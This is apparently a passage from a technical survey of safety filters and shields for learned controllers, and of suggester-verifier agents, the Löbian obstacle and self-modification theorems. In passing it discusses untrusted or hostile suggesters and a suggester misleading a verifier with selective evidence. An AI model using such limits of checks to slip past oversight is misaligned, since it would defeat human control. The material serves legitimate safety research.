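Engineers used fallback controllers long before they used them to supervise learned policies. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed the Simplex architecture, which combines an advanced controller, a simple baseline controller and a decision module that switches between them. According to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), engineers certify the baseline controller and the decision module in advance but do not need to certify the advanced controller.

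Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that the decision module can't rely on checking only the next step, because physical systems have inertia. In the original design, engineers therefore work out offline which states the baseline controller can recover from. If the system and its limits are linear, they can find the controller and the switching rule by solving a standard optimisation problem. No comparably direct method exists for nonlinear systems.

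*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common switching rule. The rule shrinks the recoverable region by a margin and hands control to the baseline controller when the system leaves the smaller region. The margin depends on how fast the state can change and how long one control step lasts. The switching decision is based on the current state, and the margin covers whatever the advanced controller might do before the next decision.

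Designs also differ in when they hand control back. The design in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) waits until the baseline controller has stabilised the system. This helps stability because frequent switching between two controllers can make a system oscillate even if each is stable by itself. The induction proof does not require the wait, and in Bastani's algorithm the learned policy regains control as soon as one of its proposals passes the check.

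### Terminal sets and the predictive safety filter

Researchers in model predictive control use the same proof for a different purpose. A predictive controller plans N actions, carries out the first and then plans again from the new state. Engineers require the last state of each plan to lie in a terminal set, where a simple local controller can keep the system safe. At the next step, the predictive controller can then always form a safe plan by dropping the first action of the old plan and appending one action from the local controller. *Data-Driven Tube-Based Zonotopic Predictive Control With Nonconvex Layered Terminal Sets* (2026) calls this the standard shift argument.

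*Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) turns such a planner into an action check called the predictive safety filter. The filter searches for a plan that ends in the terminal set and whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one. If the proposed action can begin such a plan, the filter leaves it unchanged. If the search fails, the filter plans again with a horizon one step shorter, for which the rest of the previous plan is always a solution. After repeated failures, the horizon shrinks to zero. By then the system has reached the terminal set, and the local controller takes over.

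This search makes the filter more permissive than one with a fixed fallback. For the car at (6, 3), a four-step plan can hold the speed once and then brake three times, so the filter approves the move to (3, 3). The terminal set can also be small and simple, because planning enlarges the region from which the filter can guarantee safety. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes the drawback as a shift of effort from offline computation to online optimisation. For nonlinear systems, the filter has to solve a nonconvex problem at every step, which is much harder than simulating one policy.

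Wabersich and Zeilinger also replace the exact model with one whose error has a bound. A small error early in a plan can grow into a larger one later, so the filter tightens the limits a little more at each planned step. At step i, it shrinks them by the fraction

εᵢ = ε(1 − ρ^(i/2)) / (1 − ρ^(1/2)).

Here ε sets the tightening at the first step, and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, describes how slowly feedback control can correct a deviation from the plan. They prove that, for every ε, the filter keeps the system safe with the chosen probability if the model error is small enough and a plan exists at the start.

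Longer plans don't always make the filter more permissive, because the formula tightens the limits with each step. In the pendulum example, ε is 0.02, ρ is 0.99 and the plan has 20 steps, so the limits at its end are 38 per cent tighter than the real ones. With 58 steps and the same settings, no state would satisfy the final limits.

A check can also tolerate a small chance of failure at each approval. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) describes a method that learns the model from data and approves an action if the fallback would return the system to T with high probability. Its bound on the chance of failure over the whole run is the sum of the risks accepted at each step. To keep the total within 1 per cent over 10,000 steps, the check can accept at most a one-in-a-million risk at each step.

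### Which parts of the fallback need a proof

Model predictive shielding simulates one fallback instead of searching for a plan. Bastani divides this fallback into a recovery policy, which brings the robot to a safe state of rest, and an equilibrium policy, which keeps it there. Only the equilibrium policy needs a proof. The recovery policy can be trained with reinforcement learning because the check simulates it before approving each action. If it is badly trained, it fails in simulation and the check refuses more actions, but this doesn't cause accidents. A robot without a recovery policy would be safe but could never leave its resting states.

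Mehmood and colleagues do without a certified fallback controller. In their design, an unverified baseline controller proposes a sequence of commands that begins with the advanced controller's command. The decision module checks that the system stays safe if it follows the sequence and then repeats the last command forever. Where disturbances are possible, the module computes all the states they could lead to. If the sequence passes, the module stores it and carries out the first command. If a later sequence fails or arrives too late, the module continues with the stored one.

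The safety proof again works by induction, since the module only replaces one safe sequence with another. Both controllers can be wrong at every step without causing a violation, as long as the system starts with a safe sequence. Engineers still have to trust the decision module and its model, and they need an argument that the final command is safe to repeat forever.

Mehmood and colleagues note that a module that rejects every new sequence would also satisfy this theorem, so they prove a second one about permissiveness. The advanced controller keeps control at every step if each of its commands leaves some safe sequence available, the baseline controller always finds one, and the module accepts every safe sequence it receives.

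### Approving more actions

Model predictive shielding loses some permissiveness because it requires the fallback to be able to take over right after the next action. A filter called gatekeeper simulates the agent's own policy for longer and looks for the latest moment at which the fallback could still take over. Kim, Menon and colleagues prove that gatekeeper leaves the agent's policy unchanged in every state where model predictive shielding does, as long as gatekeeper's search includes the next decision time.

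Suppose the car's controller at (6, 3) would hold the speed once and then brake fully. Gatekeeper simulates it through (3, 3) and (1, 2) to (0, 1), where even the alternating fallback stops the car at once, so it approves the action. The filter needs a good enough model of the controller to simulate it, and the car must follow the simulated path until the fallback can take over. If the controller held the speed again at (3, 3), the car would crash. Gatekeeper is therefore more permissive but less independent of the controller.

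A short simulation also causes refusals. The alternating fallback takes 2v − 1 steps to park the car, so a check with N = 3 refuses every speed above 2, however distant the wall is. Uzun and Daş (2026) solve this problem in *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* by enlarging the terminal set during operation. Their filter stores small regions along fallback paths it has found safe. Each region leads into another stored region or into the original terminal set, and later simulations need only reach a stored region or the original set. They prove that the fallback never leaves the enlarged set, so the induction still holds.

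In the car example, the filter could store the state (2, 2) with the fallback about to brake. A simulation from (6, 3) reaches that state in two steps, so the check can approve speed 3 there without a longer horizon. It would still reject (3, 3), because the alternating fallback crashes from that state no matter how long the simulation runs.

Only a better fallback, or more fallbacks to choose from, can remove this last kind of refusal. If designers supply several, an action can pass when any of them could keep the system safe afterwards. The proof still works if the filter records which fallback passed. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) applies this idea to Simplex designs with several candidate controllers. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) instead computes the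 fallback and its terminal set together, since the size of the approved set depends on both.

A good fallback does not help if the check cannot distinguish safe situations from unsafe ones. Mootz and colleagues study filters whose input is a latent, a compressed numerical summary that a neural network produces from camera images and other sensor data. They group the recorded situations and actions into cells of similar cases and count the safe cases that share a cell with an unsafe one. If 200 of 1,000 safe cases do, a filter that accepts or rejects each cell as a whole must reject at least 20 per cent of the safe cases to reject all the unsafe ones.

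A filter that reads the latent itself can distinguish between states in the same cell, unless their latents are identical. A second network trained specifically on safety can recover information that the first one discarded, but only if the sensors recorded it.

### When stopping is not safe

The fallback needs an end state, which for the car is a standstill. Stopping is not always safe, because other vehicles may hit a car that stops in a traffic lane. Mehmood and colleagues suggest a fallback that steers to the side of the road before stopping. For a drone, they suggest flying to the nearest emergency landing site.

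A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air. Mehmood and colleagues propose that a group of such aircraft fly in non-intersecting circles, which gives people time to intervene. Circling is safe only while the fuel lasts, so these circles would not be a controlled invariant set in a model that includes fuel. A guarantee without a time limit would need a fallback that also lands the aircraft.

Doing nothing can be safe in one resting state and unsafe in another. In the terminal set of Wabersich and Zeilinger's example, the pendulum hangs near its lowest point and turns slowly, so the local controller can safely apply zero force. In Bastani's example, a pole balanced upright on a cart stays up without any action if it is still, but the slightest disturbance makes it fall. His fallback therefore keeps correcting the cart's motion, and a separate computation finds a region around the upright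 position within which these corrections are certain to work.

Moving obstacles can make a resting place unsafe after the system has reached it. Kim, Menon and colleagues describe a robot in a narrow corridor that an obstacle repeatedly passes through. The obstacle fills the corridor's width and moves at 3 metres per second, twice the robot's top speed, so the robot cannot safely stop in its path or outrun it. The fallback policy has to move the robot into a pocket in the side wall and keep it there.

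When obstacles move, *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) points out, the check must compare each simulated position with where the obstacles will be at that moment. The system also needs a safe way to continue after the simulation ends. Designers therefore have to predict the obstacles' motion as well as the system's. If they cannot rule out that an obstacle will enter the resting place, that place does not qualify as a terminal set.

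Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* that assuming a fallback, such as a recovery controller or an emergency action, may be unrealistic in many physical systems. They instead use recorded transitions to estimate the states from which some policy can keep the system safe with high probability for a fixed number of steps. Designers must still supply the shield's initial set of states. They must also know the features that determine the transition probabilities, so they replace knowledge of a fallback with assumptions about how the system behaves.

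## Suggester-verifier agents and what a proof about one action must cover

A fallback policy can also protect an agent that justifies its actions by mathematical proof. In a suggester-verifier agent, an untrusted component proposes an action with a proof that it is at least as good as the fallback policy's, and a trusted component checks the proof. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studied this design for agents that can rewrite their own programs. One action of such an agent can replace its whole policy, so a proof about that action must cover what the new policy will do.

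### The target theorem

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent that makes one observation o and then takes one action a. A fallback policy gives a default action, fallback(o), for every observation. A program called the suggester looks for a better action and returns either an error or an action with a formal proof. The agent takes the suggested action if the proof is valid and the default action otherwise.

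The proof must establish the target theorem,

EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback(o)),

in a fixed formal theory T, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. EU(o, a) is the expected utility of taking action a after observing o, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent never has to calculate this number. It needs only a definition of EU, which contains its whole model of the environment, because a proof can show that one value is at least as large as another without computing either.

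If everything T proves is true, the agent does at least as well as its fallback after every observation, because it takes either the fallback's action or one that T proves to be no worse. The argument assumes nothing about the suggester, which may be unreliable or even hostile. Fallenstein and Soares propose doing nothing as a first fallback, since this is unlikely to destroy the world, and rely on the suggester to find something useful. Doing nothing would be unsafe in a car at speed, so the fallback there would have to be braking.

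The definition of EU determines whether the theorem covers enough of the future. Suppose the car from the earlier sections is nine cells from the wall at speed 3, and its fallback is full braking. If EU is 1 for a run without a crash and 0 otherwise, accelerating scores 0 because it leads to the dead end (5, 4). Braking scores 1, so no true theorem supports accelerating. If EU scored only the next state, both actions would score 1, and the suggester could prove the theorem for accelerating even though it leads to a crash. The verifier would check the proof the same way under either definition.

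The theorem also compares two actions without limiting risk. Suppose the fallback's expected utility is 0.5, and another action leads to utility 1 with probability 0.6 and to utility 0 otherwise. That action passes because its expected utility is 0.6, even if the outcome with utility 0 is a catastrophe. Designers who want a safety guarantee have to build it into the expected utility, for example by defining it as the probability of never breaking the safety rule.

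### An action includes the agent's next program

A rule such as Schneider's ban on sending messages after a file read concerns only the current action and a short record of the past. Fallenstein and Soares's target theorem covers much more, because they define an action to include the agent's resulting internal state. A robot's action, for example, includes both a command to its arm and the program that will choose the next command. The model treats keeping the old program like any other option.

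This definition follows from viewing the agent as part of its environment. In many theoretical models, the agent is outside the world it acts on. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reward-maximising agent, is defined on the assumption that its future versions will also maximise expected utility. A physical agent cannot rely on this assumption, because outside forces may interfere with its workings and it may later adopt a very different design. It therefore has to establish that its future versions will behave well.

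Let π′ be the policy that action a leaves in place, and let o′ be the next observation. The expected utility of a is then

EU(o, a) = P′(∗) · EU′∗ + Σ P′(o′) · EU′(o′, π′(o′)),

where the sum runs over all possible next observations. P′(o′) is the probability of observing o′, and EU′ is the expected utility from that point on. The symbol ∗ stands for a breakdown after which the agent no longer works as a program that observes and acts, and EU′∗ is the expected utility in that case. The formula includes the new policy's response to every possible observation, so a proof about one action is also a proof about a policy.

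### How an agent approves a successor

The agent may want to install a successor of the same design, with its own suggester, fallback policy and theory T′. If the agent could predict everything the successor would do, it would gain little from a more capable successor, so it needs a reason to trust actions it cannot predict. MIRI named this problem Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge, and announced a technical report about it in *New report* (2015).

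Fallenstein and Soares's proof relies on two conditions, which T must be able to prove. We can call them the fallback condition and the trust condition.

- **Fallback condition.** If the successor always followed its own fallback policy, the expected utility of installing it would be at least that of the old fallback. In symbols, P′(∗) · EU′∗ + Σ P′(o′) · EU′(o′, fallback′(o′)) ≥ EU(o, fallback(o)).
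- **Trust condition.** Whatever T′ proves is true. Formally, for every statement φ(n) about a number n, T proves "if T′ proves φ(n), then φ(n)".

By inspecting the successor's source code, the agent can prove in T that the successor will always either follow its fallback or take an action that T′ proves to be at least as good. The trust condition implies that what T′ proves about such an action is true, so the successor's action is at least as good as its fallback's after every observation. Averaging over the observations shows that installing the successor is at least as good as installing its fallback policy alone. By the fallback condition, installing that policy is at least as good as following the old fallback. Installing the successor is therefore at least as good as following the old fallback, which is the target theorem for this action.

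The fallback condition resembles recursive feasibility in a predictive safety filter, which requires each approved action to leave a safe continuation available. Here, though, the fallback may change as long as the replacement is good enough. The trust condition has no counterpart in those filters because no approved action can alter the filter. Designers verify the filter once, from outside, and it never has to check a proposed replacement for itself.

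Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, adapts the proof to cases where writing the successor may fail. He represents the world as a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows show which variables influence which others. The agent occupies one node and tries to program another. In the simplest version, the agent must prove that the other node will certainly run the intended program. That is rarely realistic, because cosmic rays, malfunctions or rival agents may interfere. Soares therefore adds the possibility of failure to the fallback condition:

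P(failure) · EU(failure) + P(success) · EU(new fallback) ≥ EU(old fallback).

Suppose the old fallback is worth 0.5, the new one is worth 0.6, and a failed attempt is worth 0. If the chance of failure is 10 per cent, the left side is 0.54 and the condition holds; if it is 20 per cent, the left side is 0.48 and the condition fails. The new suggester might be likely to find far better actions, but the condition does not count them, so in the second case the agent would need a different proof to approve the successor.

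The rest of the proof stays the same, except that a failed attempt replaces the breakdown ∗. Soares gives the example of Botworld, a simulated grid of robots that can program one another. An agent there that knows the rules well enough can prove that its action installs the intended program. His version also allows the successor to have a different internal design, as long as each of the successor's actions either matches its fallback or has a proof in T′.

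### The Löbian obstacle

An agent that improves its suggester would normally want to keep its proof system, so that T′ = T. The trust condition then requires T to prove that everything T proves is true. When φ is the false statement 0 = 1, T must prove that it never proves 0 = 1, which means proving its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory of this kind can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, including the target theorem for every action.

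Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, is more precise. If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" for some statement φ, then T already proves φ. The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ", and it has three steps:

1. If T proves L, then T also proves φ. A proof of L gives T the statement "if T proves L, then φ", and T can confirm that the proof of L exists. T can carry out this whole argument itself.
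2. T also has the assumption "if T proves φ, then φ". Together with the first step, this gives "if T proves L, then φ", which is equivalent to L. T therefore proves L.
3. Because T proves L, it can confirm that it does so, and φ follows.

For the agent, φ is the statement that, after a given observation, a given action is at least as good as the successor's fallback. If T satisfied the trust condition for itself, it would prove this statement for every action and every observation. The fallback would then be the worst possible policy according to T, and the verifier would accept any suggestion.

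Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. An agent that uses ZFC does not draw these absurd conclusions, but it also lacks the trust condition, so it cannot use this argument to justify even an obviously harmless rewrite. Mathematicians generally assume that ZFC is consistent, but the agent cannot act on that assumption because its verifier accepts only proofs in ZFC.

The obstacle arises when the successor is meant to keep accepting suggestions that nobody can predict. If the successor instead follows a fixed policy simple enough to analyse, such as full braking, the agent can prove in T how good the successor's actions are. This proof works like a policy certificate and requires no general claim about what T′ proves.

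*a simple model of the loebstacle* studies agents that have no unknown suggester but still search for proofs. Each agent considers its options in decreasing order of utility and takes the first one for which it finds a proof. All the agents use the same theory, and each can continue, quit or explode. Ideally they would continue indefinitely, but self-trust can still fail in this model, depending on which utilities each agent considers and in what order.

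### The procrastination paradox

Fallenstein and Soares also give an example of what goes wrong when an agent trusts its future reasoning too much. The agent's goal is to press a button, and it does not care when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and waiting leaves it with the same program in exactly the same situation.

The agent reasons that if it waits now, then at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that it will do so later. Either way, it will eventually press the button, so it concludes that waiting is as good as pressing now, and it waits. It reasons the same way at every step, so it never presses the button.

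In the formal version, pressing is the fallback and has an expected utility of 1. The expected utility of waiting equals that of whatever the same agent does next. If T satisfied the trust condition for itself, the proof for approving successors would show that waiting is at least as good as pressing. Each approval relies on a later decision, and because there is no last decision, the agent could keep waiting and never press.

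This is a failure of progress, not safety, because the agent could still press the button after any finite number of delays. The delivery drone that could wait forever had the same problem. Passing responsibility to the next step works for a safety rule, since a run contains no violation if none of its steps causes one. A goal needs an added condition, such as a deadline. If the agent had to press the button within ten steps, waiting at the tenth would be worse than pressing, and a theory that proves only true statements could not prove otherwise.

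An agent that uses ZFC presses the button immediately, because it cannot prove that waiting is as good and so follows its fallback. The Löbian obstacle therefore prevents the paradox in this case, and any way around the obstacle has to avoid bringing the paradox back. Replacing proofs with probabilities does not guarantee that the paradox stays away. Fallenstein and Soares report that a probabilistic system by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which was meant to get around the obstacle, allows the paradox in almost the same form.

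### Chains of theories

An agent can satisfy the trust condition by giving each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the axioms that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can then approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites the agent uses T₀, and the same argument cannot justify another rewrite. The theories are all consistent, assuming ZFC and the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size so large that ZFC cannot prove it exists.

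Starting at a higher number only postpones the end. Each successor also has fewer axioms than its predecessor, so it may fail to prove target theorems that its predecessor could prove. The limit can affect ordinary actions as well as deliberate rewrites, because in the model, keeping the present program counts as choosing a successor.

Fallenstein had earlier found an infinite sequence of theories that prove only truths and in which each theory can trust the next. The theories are numbered upward instead of downward, so the sequence never runs out. The trust covers only statements of the form "for every ℓ, ψ(k, ℓ)", where a computer can decide whether ψ holds for any given k and ℓ. For example, ψ could state that the agent does not destroy the world in the first ℓ steps.

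Safety properties can be stated in this form, but a claim such as "the agent will eventually press the button" cannot. An agent can therefore have a kind of trust in its successors' safety proofs that does not extend to their claims that they will make progress.

Fallenstein and Soares extend the result to expected utility by discounting the future. They give the utility received at time t a weight γₜ and require the weights to have a finite sum. The utility still to come after any given time is then at most the sum of the remaining weights. This lets them rewrite the target theorem as a condition that must hold for every pair of times t and t′:

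Σᵢ₌₀ᵗ γᵢ · EU(o, a, i) + Σᵢ₌ₜ₊₁^∞ γᵢ ≥ Σᵢ₌₀ᵗ′ γᵢ · EU(o, fallback(o), i).

The left side of the condition assumes the best possible future after time t, while the right side ignores the fallback's utility after time t′. If the utilities, the weights and their total are computable fractions, a computer can check each instance, so the theorem has the form that the ascending theories require. An agent can then justify an unlimited series of rewrites, although Fallenstein and Soares only outline this proof. Discounting also gives the agent a reason to press the button now, because pressing it later would be worth less.

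They still consider finding a fully satisfying solution an open problem. *Vingean Reflection*, a summary of open problems from a MIRI workshop, gives a similar assessment. The existing solutions handle both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox, which makes their remaining flaws harder to see.

### Gödel machines

Fallenstein and Soares took the idea of a target theorem from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. His *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs. It does so only after proving that switching immediately to the new program has higher utility than keeping the current one.

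If the machine leaves its program as it is, it keeps searching for better rewrites. The target theorem therefore compares the proposed rewrite with every alternative that the machine might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that, if the machine's axioms are consistent, any rewrite it carries out is globally optimal, meaning that waiting for another would be worse. A relaxed version of the target theorem requires only that the rewrite be at least as good as continuing the search.

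In Fallenstein and Soares's terms, a Gödel machine is a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback is to remain a suggester-verifier agent. It meets the Löbian obstacle when it tries to approve another Gödel machine with the same theory. It also has trouble proving that a rewrite beats its fallback, because the proof needs an upper bound on how well the machine would do if it stayed the same. The machine cannot prove its own theory consistent, so it cannot rule out that its later self will find a contradiction. That later self could use the contradiction to "prove" the target theorem for any rewrite and might happen to choose the best one, so the machine cannot show that the present rewrite is better.

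Braking does not cause this problem, because we can predict what a braking car will do without trusting any future proof. But the value of the Gödel machine's fallback depends on the proof system whose reliability is in question.

However, Fallenstein and Soares's conclusion that such a machine can never prove an action strictly better than its fallback seems too broad. Schmidhuber describes a machine partway through a long set-up phase that earns no reward, in an environment where repeatedly pressing a lever earns the maximum reward. A short proof can show that the machine should start pressing the lever now, because nothing it did later could recover the reward lost by continuing the set-up. The obstacle applies when the comparison depends on how good the machine's later choices would be. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore improvements it cannot prove, and argues that humans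 could not do much about such cases either.

### Proving each action or proving the system

The main advantage of proofs about single actions is that the suggester can remain untrusted and unknown. Engineers can replace it with a better one without proving anything new. They need to trust only the verifier, the theory T and the definition of EU. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013) gives another argument for proof. If each rewrite in a long series had its own independent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would grow with every rewrite. A valid proof from true axioms adds no such chance, whereas a rewrite that passes statistical tests can still carry one.

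*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) applies this approach to programming languages. In the systems it describes, an untrusted proposer, such as a language model, submits a change to the system with evidence that the change is acceptable, and a small trusted gate checks the evidence. In the paper's main example, programs can modify the interpreter that runs them, and the evidence is a proof that the kernel of the Lean proof assistant checks.

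Each change in this example must be a conservative extension, meaning it may add new behaviour but must preserve existing behaviour. One acceptable change lets a number act as a multiplication, so (2 3 4) evaluates to 24 while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The gate rejects a change that would double every numerical result. A conservative extension of a conservative extension also preserves the original behaviour, so checking each change against this rule is enough to guarantee that the original behaviour is preserved after any number of changes.

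Amin's system can modify the gate's criteria, but only through another gate one level up. The Lean kernel remains trusted throughout. The system avoids the Löbian obstacle because it never has to prove that the kernel is sound, but this means relying on a component that the proposer's changes cannot replace. The guarantee also covers only how programs run, which is far easier to define exactly than the effects of an action in the physical world.

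Fallenstein and Soares call formal logic a poor tool for reasoning about the physical environment, though a natural one for reasoning about source code. Their model can describe uncertain environments, but the agent still needs a logical proof about its expected utility. In the discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky argues that separating the suggester from the verifier fails for agents that reason by probability. New evidence can reverse a judgement of probability, whereas adding premises can't invalidate a logical proof, so a suggester could mislead the verifier by presenting only the evidence that favours its action.

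Abram Demski, who has continued this line of research, objected more broadly in an online discussion that he would rather prove safety properties of the whole system than logically prove a safety predicate for every action. In his view, the overall proof should show that these properties survive self-modification under reasonable assumptions, and researchers should also examine what happens when the assumptions are slightly wrong. He has lost interest in solutions based on Löb's theorem because he expects probabilistic results to be strong enough and to rely on methods that are less suspicious.

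The two approaches differ mainly in who must produce the proof about the future, and when. In a suggester-verifier agent, the suggester must find a new proof for each action while the agent is running. In Demski's approach, researchers prove beforehand that agents of a certain kind have no reason to abandon the properties that matter.

### What *Understanding Trust* proves

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) pursue the second approach in *Understanding Trust*. They define an agent at one moment as trusting an agent at another if the first does not prefer to modify the second. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them over time. The paper presents its theorems as preliminary mathematical sketches.

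The theorems concern updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent chooses the response it would have wanted to commit to before making its observation. Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, chooses the best response to each observation separately, while UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy at once.

Choosing responses separately can lead to a worse result even if each choice is reasonable. Suppose an agent chooses twice between a green and a red button, and forgets the first choice before making the second. It receives $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If an agent using UDT 1.0 expects to press red in the other choice, it presses red in this one too and gets $5. An agent using UDT 1.1 compares complete policies, so it presses green both times.

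Demski and colleagues show that a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They assume only fairness, meaning that utility depends on the agent's outward behaviour and not on how the agent produces it. For every policy that modifies the agent, another produces the same behaviour without modification and so has the same expected utility. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent settles all its future actions in a single calculation and never has to trust a later decision. They want a proof that meets the Vingean principle, which means the proof cannot require the earlier agent to be able to predict what the later one will do.

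UDT 1.0 comes closer to this, since it makes each decision separately. The paper's first theorem about UDT 1.0 excludes cases like the two buttons by assuming that if some policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good when the agent considers it alone. The paper calls this assumption bold and unjustifiable, because it nearly amounts to assuming that the agent trusts its own decisions.

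Their third theorem replaces it with more specific assumptions:

- **Limited self-modification.** A self-modifying action changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation and cannot force further self-modification.
- **Fairness.** Forcing a future response has the same expected utility as leaving the program alone and giving that response anyway.
- **Knowledge of the decision procedure.** The agent knows that it follows UDT 1.0, but not which actions it will choose.
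- **Action coordination.** The agent is certain that choosing the later response alone gives the same answer as choosing it together with the best present action that involves no self-modification.
- **Faith in joint argmax.** The agent expects its own method of choosing the later response to do at least as well as the best specific pair of responses.

The proof starts with an arbitrary self-modifying action. By the fairness assumption, this action is worth no more than some ordinary action paired with the later response that the self-modification would have forced, and that pair is worth no more than the best available pair. The assumptions about coordination and joint choice then imply that the agent can do as well by taking the best ordinary action now and leaving the later response to its future self. The agent therefore does not strictly prefer to modify itself, though it may be indifferent.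 The theorem applies equally to agents with harmful goals.

The last assumption is the most demanding. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. The agent must either estimate the value of its future action as accurately as if it could predict that action, or overestimate it. It does not need to predict the action itself. According to *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an error in this estimate carries over to the final result without growing, so the error would have to shrink towards zero as the agent learns.

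The proof also requires the agent to have probabilities about its own probabilities. Demski and colleagues suggest that Christiano's framework for probabilistic self-reference could make this step rigorous, but no real computer could carry out the calculations. Fallenstein found the procrastination paradox in the same framework. For agents with limited computing power, Demski and colleagues propose building on logical induction, a theory of how an agent can revise its beliefs about mathematical facts it has not yet worked out. They conjecture that extra conditions on those beliefs would allow a more realistic theorem, but have not proved one.

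## Limits on the risk of each action do not bound the risk of the whole run

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of causing harm. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one action causes harm is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Without independence, that chance could be anywhere from 0.1 to 100 per cent. A check that limits only the risk of each action therefore gives little protection over a long run.

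Absolute safety avoids this problem because any number of zero risks adds up to zero. A shield based on the viable set can therefore prevent every violation without blocking any safe policy. Where zero risk is impossible or would rule out most useful actions, designers count a policy as safe if its risk over the whole run is at most ν. When ν is above zero, an action check cannot always both keep the risk within ν and allow every safe policy.

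### Comparing each action with the safest one

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, designed an action check for environments where every action may carry some risk. Let Q(s, a) be the probability of an eventual violation if the agent takes action a in state s and acts as safely as possible from then on. Let V(s) be the lowest of these values in state s. A δ-shield approves the action if

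δ · Q(s, a) ≤ V(s),

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 1, the shield approves only the safest actions. With δ = 0.5, it approves actions up to twice as risky as the safest one, and with δ = 0 it approves everything.

Jansen and colleagues chose a relative limit because a fixed one could leave no permitted action in a dangerous state. A δ-shield always permits the safest action, and they prove that it never raises the lowest risk the agent can achieve. This theorem covers only the safest policy that the shield permits and does not limit the risk of the others.

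Heck and colleagues show the gap with a small example, which we can picture as a drone's flight. The drone passes two junctions and then a final stretch where it crashes with probability 0.1 whatever it does. At each junction it can take a harmless detour or a shortcut that crashes it with probability 0.1. The total risk is 0.1 with two detours, 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 with one shortcut and 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271 with two. If ν is 0.2, the drone may take either shortcut but not both.

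At each junction, Q is 0.19 for the shortcut and 0.1 for the detour. A δ-shield therefore allows both shortcuts if δ is at most 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53, and neither if δ is higher. No value of δ works for this flight, because the lower values permit a total risk of 0.271 and the higher ones block two safe policies.

The total risk grows with the length of the flight. With 20 such junctions, a shield with δ = 0.5 would allow every shortcut, and a drone that took them all would face a total risk of 89 per cent. The shield would allow them because it compares each shortcut with the safest way to continue from that junction and doesn't count the risk the drone has already taken.

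A δ-shield can also fail on a single decision. Suppose ν is 0.2 and the safest action has a risk of 0.2. An action with a risk of 0.3 breaks the limit, yet it passes if δ is 0.5. If the safest action has no risk, the shield blocks every action with any risk unless δ is zero. Heck and colleagues also use a version that limits the difference between the two risks instead of their ratio. This version can permit small risks where the safest action has none. But each of the drone's shortcuts raises the risk by 0.09, so it also allows both shortcuts or neither.

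### Why no shield can do both

A check with a memory could solve the drone's problem by allowing the second shortcut only after a detour. Heck and colleagues therefore consider shields that remember the whole run so far, including the probabilities with which the agent chose its actions. They prove that even these shields face a limit:

**For every threshold ν strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP with five states in which no shield both makes every policy safe and leaves every safe policy unchanged.**

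Another drone example can illustrate their proof, which starts with ν = 0.5. From the start, a gust carries the drone east or west with equal probability. On either side it can land safely or fly on, and flying on always ends in a crash. The five states are the start, east, west, landed and crashed. A policy that flies on from only one side has a risk of 0.5, so it is safe, but a policy that flies on from both sides is certain to crash.

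Suppose a shield had both properties, and the policy that always flies on has reached the east side. There are two cases:

- **The shield changes the choice.** It then does the same to a policy that flies on in the east but would have landed in the west, because up to this point the two policies look identical. That policy is safe, so the shield should have left it unchanged.
- **The shield leaves the choice unchanged.** It must then intervene in the west, or the drone would crash for certain. But it then also intervenes against a policy that lands in the east and flies on in the west, which is safe.

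Either way, the shield lacks one of the two properties. The argument extends to any other ν if the gust carries the drone to each side with probability x, straight into a crash with probability ν − x, and to a safe landing otherwise. Here x is a positive number no larger than either ν or 1 − ν. Flying on in only one place then gives a total risk of exactly ν, and flying on in both gives ν + x.

More memory or computing power would not help the shield, because the risk of a policy is an average over both directions of the gust and the shield observes only one flight. In the east, it has no information about what the policy would have done in the west. A certifier who has the whole policy can look at both choices, calculate the risk and reject only the policies whose risk exceeds ν.

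### Assuming the best or the worst about other paths

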